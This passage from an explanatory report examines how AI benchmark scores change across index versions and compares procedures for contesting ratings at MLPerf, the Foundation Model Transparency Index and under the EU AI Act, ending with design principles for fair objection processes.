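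Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, to stop developers from training models on published questions. The Chinese news site IT之家 concluded in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the new version had removed score inflation caused by public questions. That may partly explain Kimi's fall in rank, but one of its widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, a public test, where it scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between the two models. If Kimi had owed its earlier rank to training on public questions, it would probably have done comparatively well on a public test. Pearl also reports a different explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, that Chinese developers had not made science and mathematics a priority. Kimi's fall in rank after the index changed isn't enough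 to tell which explanation is right.

GPT-6 Astra moved in the opposite direction even faster. On 3 September it scored 61 points on the index, behind at least four other models. The next day Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, and Astra ranked second. 장 (2026) asked the firm's co-founder George Cameron about such shifts in a ZDNet Korea interview, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. He replied that scores and ranks naturally change as expectations of AI develop, and that the firm applies the same method to every model.

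Treating every model equally makes the new ranking fair, but it doesn't show why the ranking changed. Version 4.2 combined a correction, the SciCode regrade, with two new tests and new weights. One new test, GDP.pdf, covers long professional documents. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra led it with 33.2%, against 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. Adding this test probably helped Astra, but nobody outside the firm can calculate how much of its rise came from the correction. Releasing the correction first, as its own version, would have separated its effect from that of the other changes. Artificial Analysis did this in November with version 5.0.1, changing only the grading of one physics test and regrading every model on it.

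### Why a time series must not cross versions

The best score on the Intelligence Index has fallen twice in 2026, although the models have improved:

| Date | Version | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | 3 | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 50 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 63 |
| September 2026, before version 4.2 | 4.1.1 | 66 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 |

Artificial Analysis had replaced three older tests with harder ones, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* explains, so a line through these points would show a misleading 23-point drop in January. Subtracting scores from different versions is meaningless. A new model that scores 60 on version 5 has not necessarily done worse than one that scored 63 on version 4.1.1.

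The clean solution is to score the old models on the new version. Artificial Analysis rescored only the newest of them, so Globaia could no longer use the index to show progress since 2023 and switched to another in November. Old results can also become hard to find. The blogger datamager reports having to recover Artificial Analysis's old leaderboards from the Internet Archive because the site no longer displays them.

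When a full rescoring is too expensive, statisticians can link versions of a test through models scored on both. If several models all scored lower on the new version than on the old one, the difference in their scores gives an estimate of how much harder the new version is. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this idea to combine many benchmarks on one scale, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from models with scores on more than one. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Artificial Analysis introduced a similar Progress Index alongside version 5.

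Linking works best when the tests measure roughly the same ability. Kimi fell further than its rivals when the index changed, so no single conversion from version 4 to version 5 could be right for all of them. Linked scores are also provisional. Epoch AI recalculates its whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so a 2023 model's score can shift by a few points without a new test. A chart based on such an index therefore needs the date of the calculation as well as the dates of the models.

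## What does a formal objection procedure look like?

The disputes over Chatbot Arena and ARC-AGI-3 played out largely in blog posts, with no deadline or judge that both sides had accepted. The fullest written procedure for contesting a rating belongs to MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. Its disputes are about whether a company's code followed the rules, because MLPerf does not rate what the models write. Two other procedures are closer to the rating of AI models and their makers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lets AI companies contest their draft scores, and a 2026 EU regulation gives them a right of reply when the European Commission is considering a fine.

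### Four weeks of review at MLPerf

The industry association MLCommons runs MLPerf and writes its rules. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. In the closed division, every company must use the same model, so a forbidden shortcut in the code can make a machine look faster than it is. The rules described here covered version 4.0 of the training tests in 2024. The tests have since reached at least version 5.0, so details of the procedure may have changed.

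A company that enters results is a submitter. The rules give this model timetable, which the organisers can adjust for each round:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Week 0, Friday | Submitters hand in their code and results by 1 p.m. Half an hour later, they all receive a summary of everyone's results |
| Week 1 | Submitters read one another's code. Objections and audit results are due on Friday |
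| Week 2 | The accused company replies on Monday. On Tuesday the review committee settles the easy cases and requests information on the others. The information is due on Wednesday, and the committee decides the rest on Thursday |
| Week 3 | The committee finalises the scores on Tuesday. Wednesday is the deadline for corrected code and the last chance to withdraw a result |
| Week 4, Wednesday | MLCommons publishes all the results at once |

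The process takes 26 days. An objection is an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub that cites the offending lines, the rule they break and, where relevant, the lines of MLCommons' reference code that differ. It lists the objecting company and the accused one. Other companies can add their names, and an objector can remove its name if it decides the objection was mistaken. If no objector's name is left at the deadline, the objection lapses.

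The two companies are supposed to discuss the objection before the committee rules on it. If the accused company accepts the objection, it can start fixing the problem immediately. Otherwise, the committee decides. If it upholds the objection, it also gives some guidance on what would count as a fix. The objector then checks the corrected code. If the objector is still dissatisfied, the committee can accept the fix anyway, or ask the company to withdraw the result or move it to the open division, which permits different models.

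MLCommons requires every submitter to review at least one other submitter's results. It ranks submitters by how many results they entered and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so even a small entry that no rival cares about gets reviewed. But the two companies in a pair review each other, which gives both a reason to be lenient. Any other submitter may also object, so a lenient review matters most for entries that nobody else reads.

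In an audit, someone outside the company reruns the benchmark and compares the results, because reading the code can't show that a machine took the reported time. Audit results are due on the same day as objections, so the committee can consider both together.

### Who votes, and what happens in a tie

The review committee includes a representative of each submitter, the chairs of the relevant working groups, and MLCommons' executive director and board president. It first tries to reach "grudging consensus", a term from the rules. If that fails, the submitters vote openly, with one vote per organisation. A parent company and its subsidiaries count as one organisation.

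A simple majority decides between two options. With three or more, the committee uses a Condorcet poll, which compares the options two at a time. An option that beats each of the others wins. If no option does, the winner is the one whose worst defeat was the smallest.

Only people who have no entry in the round may break a tie. The vote goes first to a review chair from outside the submitters, then to the working group's non-submitting chairs acting together, and then, if the other chairs invite them, to the non-submitting chairs of the group that handles power measurements. If none of these is able and willing to vote, a random number generator decides, because the review has to end before the publication date and a random choice is at least impartial.

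The committee can also waive a fault that everyone agrees is real, provided the fault changes performance by less than 2% in total and does not affect the competitive order. The submitter must still correct it in future rounds. Suppose a company reports a training time of 100 minutes and a forbidden shortcut saved it one minute. If its nearest rival took 103 minutes, the committee can waive the fault. If the rival took 100.5 minutes, the committee cannot waive it, because the company would have finished behind the rival without the shortcut.

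The total matters because three faults worth 0.8% each would together exceed the limit. Such small effects are difficult to measure. For each training result, MLCommons discards the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, but it still estimates the uncertainty at about ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for the others. A submitter who reruns the corrected code and sees no slowdown has therefore not shown that the fault was worth less than 2%. The committee has to rely on many repetitions or on an analysis of what the code does.

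### Competitors as judges

MLCommons lets companies vote on objections to their own entries. It says this relies on a balance of interests, because their competitors are also on the committee. Competitors are good at finding faults because they know the hardware, can read the code, and lose sales if a faulty result stands. An independent panel with the same knowledge would be hard to recruit and would probably consist of people who had worked for the same companies.

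Alliances are a bigger problem than letting the accused company vote on its own case, since its vote and the objector's will usually cancel out. Suppose 15 companies enter a round and eight sell machines built around the same chip. Those eight can outvote the other seven to reject an objection about software they all use. The rules combine the votes of a company and its subsidiaries, but not those of a chip maker and its customers.

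A two-thirds majority of submitters can depart from the rules, or exclude an entry that conflicts with MLPerf's purpose of producing fair and useful results. This lets them reject a deceptive entry that breaks no specific rule. But they can also exclude entries that are "not of interest to the community", a phrase vague enough that established companies could use it to exclude a newcomer.

Outsiders can't check whether any of this happens. The committee's agenda, deliberations, votes and specific decisions are confidential to its members and the round's submitters. Members may reveal the general nature of a decision, and a submitter may tell its suppliers and partners what it had to change. MLCommons deletes the private record once the next round is public. Without some secrecy, companies might refuse to show rivals their unreleased code. After publication, anyone can read the code behind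 the surviving results, but readers can't learn how many objections the committee upheld or whether it treated two similar entries alike.

Committee decisions also set no precedent. Instead, MLCommons is supposed to write the lessons from a case into the rules through its normal process. This makes sense because a decision that competitors reached in two weeks of meetings may be a poor guide to later cases, while a written rule is public and applies to everyone. Until the rule changes, though, the next committee can decide an identical case differently, and only regular submitters will remember the earlier decision.

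The right to withdraw is a further weakness. Every submitter sees all the results on the first day and can withdraw its own until the third week. A company can therefore enter several systems, compare them with its rivals' and publish only those that look good. The right encourages companies to take part, but it allows the same selective reporting as private tests on Chatbot Arena. Publishing the number of withdrawn results would show how selective the reporting was without embarrassing anyone.

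MLPerf's rules provide no appeal to a different body before publication, but SPEC, a nonprofit that has benchmarked computer systems since 1988, does offer one. SPEC's *Open Systems Group Policies and Procedures Document* (2024) describes the steering committee as a court of appeal for issues that other committees refer to it. The steering committee's members come from the same pool of companies and institutions, so the panel that hears an appeal is new but may not be neutral.

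### Challenges to a published MLPerf result

After publication, the procedure becomes more independent but harder to start. Any MLCommons member can object by email, even if it did not enter that round, and the rules set no deadline. The objection must concern a result from an entry that broke the rules, and correcting the fault must reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection and give their reasons if they reject it. Otherwise, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a report of about a page that includes the accused company's response. The chairs then answer the objector or investigate further.

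The higher threshold protects published results from disputes over differences that are mostly noise. But unlike the 2% rule, it applies regardless of ranking. If a shortcut worth 3% puts a company in first place, a rival can force a correction by finding it during the review but not the day after publication, even though the code and its effect are the same.

Non-members can read the code but have no right to object to a result, so they would have to persuade a member to object for them. They can, however, complain about advertising. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let anyone report a company that misuses MLPerf scores, and the company has three business days after MLCommons contacts it to take the material down. Possible penalties include a public statement, a ban on future entries and a permanent mark of non-compliance in the results database.

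The same guidelines require companies to write "unverified" next to any score that has not been through MLCommons' review. AI developers could easily adopt this rule for the scores on their launch pages. Readers would then know whether anyone outside the company had been able to object before publication.

MLCommons also acknowledges that it sometimes modifies or invalidates published training results, and it keeps a public log of these changes. The log partly makes up for the secrecy of the review because it covers errors that the review missed.

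### How AI companies contested their transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies on how much they reveal about their AI models. A company can earn one point on each of 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the energy it used for training. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three editions, each with a different process for contesting scores.

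In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 85.2% of the time (kappa 0.67) and settled disagreements by discussion. Each of the ten companies then received its draft scores, with a source and justification for each score. The companies had two weeks to respond and could rely only on information public by 15 September 2023. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence private.

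All ten companies replied, and eight contested specific scores: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. Their 70 challenges produced a net gain of 10 points. Many challenges came from companies misunderstanding an indicator, so the researchers clarified definitions and justifications. They then rechecked all the scores, not only the contested ones.

A low success rate can mean that the draft scores were accurate, or that the researchers were reluctant to overrule themselves, since the same team gave the scores and judged the challenges. The 2023 figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. It would have helped to have someone outside the team review a sample of the rejected challenges.

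Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit their own reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the second edition of the index, and 14 did. The companies then had several weeks to contest their draft scores by email and in video meetings, and could disclose new information to earn a point. New disclosures raised the average score by 14.2 points over the whole process. That figure includes facts the companies had already put in their first reports, so it overstates what they gained by contesting scores.

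*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies. Companies had one week to give a first response, and long exchanges often followed. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. These averages probably cover only the seven companies that had written their own reports, because whole-number changes can average 9.71 across seven companies but not across 13.

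| Edition | Evidence allowed | Average indicators contested or updated | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Already public by a fixed date | 8.75 | 1.25 points |
| 2024 | Old and new disclosures | Not reported | Not reported separately |
| 2025 | Clarified, corrected or updated disclosures | 18.9 | 9.71 points |

In 2025 the companies gained about one point for every two indicators they addressed, compared with one for every seven in 2023. A likely reason is that companies could now improve their disclosures as well as argue about them. Wan and colleagues add that a few changes came from applying the criteria more consistently across companies. The increase doesn't show that the researchers had become less accurate or more lenient, and their initial agreement with each other was higher than before, at 89.4%.

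Letting companies improve during the process makes sense for an index meant to encourage disclosure. If a company publishes its energy use in response to a draft score, it has become more transparent and deserves the point. But in a test of what a model can do, a developer who submitted a better answer after seeing the mark would be changing the thing being rated. An evaluator running such a test should therefore follow the 2023 edition and accept only evidence about the original output.

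Contesting scores takes staff time but can raise them considerably. AI21 Labs gained 19 points in the 2025 response phase and finished with 66. Without those points it would have had 47, just above the companies in the middle of the ranking, which scored 26 to 46. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. Competitors also cannot use the process to challenge scores that are too high.

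### What EU law gives a provider

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission can appoint outside experts, demand access to a model and fine the model's provider. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

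The Commission can ask for far more access than an ordinary evaluator gets, including the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider can't see what the evaluators are testing and adjust the model in response. But the provider may then have no record of its own if it later wants to dispute what the model did.

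A provider can object to an outside expert who lacks the required independence or other qualifications. The Commission may end the expert's appointment if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet these criteria. In judging independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management and staff, along with any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

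The right to be heard comes later, before the Commission imposes a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply with supporting evidence. An earlier draft allowed only 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The provider can request an extension before the deadline, and the Commission may ignore replies that arrive after it.

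The reply can't exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. That is plenty for an argument about the test setup, but a provider disputing 500 marks on single items would have only 470 characters for each, about a short paragraph. Annexes don't count toward the limit, but they may contain only evidence and must be proportionate in number and length.

Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential material removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the provider names can usually see the whole file without redactions if they agree not to pass anything on. Neither they nor the provider can see the Commission's internal documents and correspondence. Under the regulation, the 21-day period keeps running while the provider waits for documents,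 so the provider would have to request an extension.

All of this is law, but the rules are less than four months old and leave important questions unanswered. They don't specify whether the file must contain every output, mark and grader prompt from an evaluation, or only a summary. A provider could not regrade anything without the outputs. The rules also don't cover what happens when a provider's rerun gives a different result. Only a contested case will show how much technical detail the Commission discloses and how it weighs such evidence.

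The right is also narrow. The regulation provides for a written reply to preliminary findings in proceedings that could lead to a fine, not to every evaluation result. In urgent cases, the Commission can act on an apparent breach before it opens proceedings, by ordering interim measures such as keeping a model off the market. The regulation covers only the Commission's own work, so it gives a developer no right to contest a score from a private leaderboard, a university or a competitor.

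### The parts that every procedure needs

These procedures were designed for different purposes, but each has to answer the same practical questions.

| | MLPerf, before publication | MLPerf, after publication | Transparency Index | EU proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Other submitters | Any MLCommons member | The rated company | The provider facing a fine |
| Time allowed | One week | No stated limit | One or two weeks for a first reply in 2023 and 2025 | At least 21 days |
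| Who decides | Submitters, if there is no consensus | At least four chairs, with a neutral investigator | The researchers who gave the scores | The Commission |

Who can object determines which errors come to light. Objections from the rated company alone would mostly raise its score, as would audits that examine only failures, so competitors need to be able to object too. Customers and independent researchers should also have this right, since they may notice errors that benefit every company. EU law partly provides for this, since a company that builds on a model can give its views before the Commission closes proceedings that began with that company's complaint.

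Opening the procedure to everyone could attract hundreds of weak objections, especially now that a language model can write one in seconds. Strict rules on **admissible evidence** can address this better than limits on who may object. MLPerf's requirement to cite the line of code and the rule is a good example to follow. In an evaluation of outputs, the objector would identify the item, the stored output and the part of the rubric or answer key that the grader misapplied. A complaint that a model "should have scored higher" would not qualify. An objection to the answer key itself needs different evidence, such as a derivation or an authoritative source.

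Objectors can meet this standard only if they can see the evidence. Benchmarks with secret questions could use the EU's arrangement for confidential files. The developer could name an outside expert, who would inspect the items and marks under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether the objection was sound. The organisers would have to check that the expert had no other ties to the developer.

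**The deadline** should depend on how much work an objection takes and be counted from the day the objector receives the evidence. A week may be enough to read a few disputed answers, but not to rerun a long evaluation. In MLPerf, a company whose submission is challenged has only a weekend between the objection deadline and its reply, which works because the company wrote the code and may already have discussed the problem with the objector. An evaluator who has just sent a developer 5,000 marked outputs should allow longer. An objection period before publication is particularly valuable because the evaluator can correct mistakes before the press reports them.

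**The decider** should be someone who did not give the first rating and has no stake in the result. None of the three procedures fully achieves this before a result is final. MLPerf's post-publication investigator comes closest, but the chairs still make the decision. Small research teams often can't afford a separate panel, and Bommasani and colleagues mention independent scorers only as a possibility for future editions. A team can at least ask one outside specialist to rule on the objections it wants to reject, since there it would be defending its own work.

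People who decide objections also have to disclose changes in their interests. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the 2025 index, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies it rated. The paper discloses this and says that all scores were final before then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions. It was right to disclose the move, but a review by someone outside the team would have been more convincing.

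**Equal treatment** means applying a ruling to every model it affects, including those whose developers never objected. Suppose model A scored 71 and model B scored 73, and each lost three points to a strict reading of the rubric. If A's developer objects and the evaluator corrects only A's score, A moves ahead with 74. Correcting both gives 74 and 76, which keeps B ahead. The evaluator should therefore search the stored outputs for similar cases before announcing any change. MLPerf's rule against precedents makes equal treatment harder over time, unless the organisers actually write each lesson into the rules.

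Similar cases are hard to recognise without **written reasons**. A short ruling can name the rule, the evidence that decided the case and the effect on the score. Rejected objections need reasons too, partly so that others don't submit the same ones. The evaluator should also publish how many objections it received, upheld and rejected. If it upholds none of 200 objections, it may be very accurate or it may be dismissing valid ones, and readers can use the written reasons to judge which.

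Finally, the procedure needs **a rule for late evidence**. Ignoring all evidence submitted after the deadline would leave known errors in place, while accepting all of it would give objectors no reason to hurry and leave every result unsettled. MLPerf decides by the size of the error, and the EU rules focus on why the evidence was missing. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the risks from the model change significantly. This works against the provider, because it revives a case that had ended without a fine. The regulation refers to applications to change the amount of a fine and to challenges before the EU's Court of Justice, but it has no matching provision for reopening a case in the provider's favour.

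A benchmark can reasonably accept late evidence if it would change a published rank or a pass-or-fail decision, or if the objector could not have obtained it earlier. Evidence that someone cheated should have no deadline. Smaller errors can wait for the next benchmark version. The same conditions have to apply whether the evidence raises or lowers a score.

A late objection is useful only if the outputs, marks and grader settings still exist. The EU's limitation period for fines is five years, and certain steps by the Commission can restart it, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The provider may have retired the model by then, so evaluators and developers should keep these records for as long as anyone can still reopen the result.
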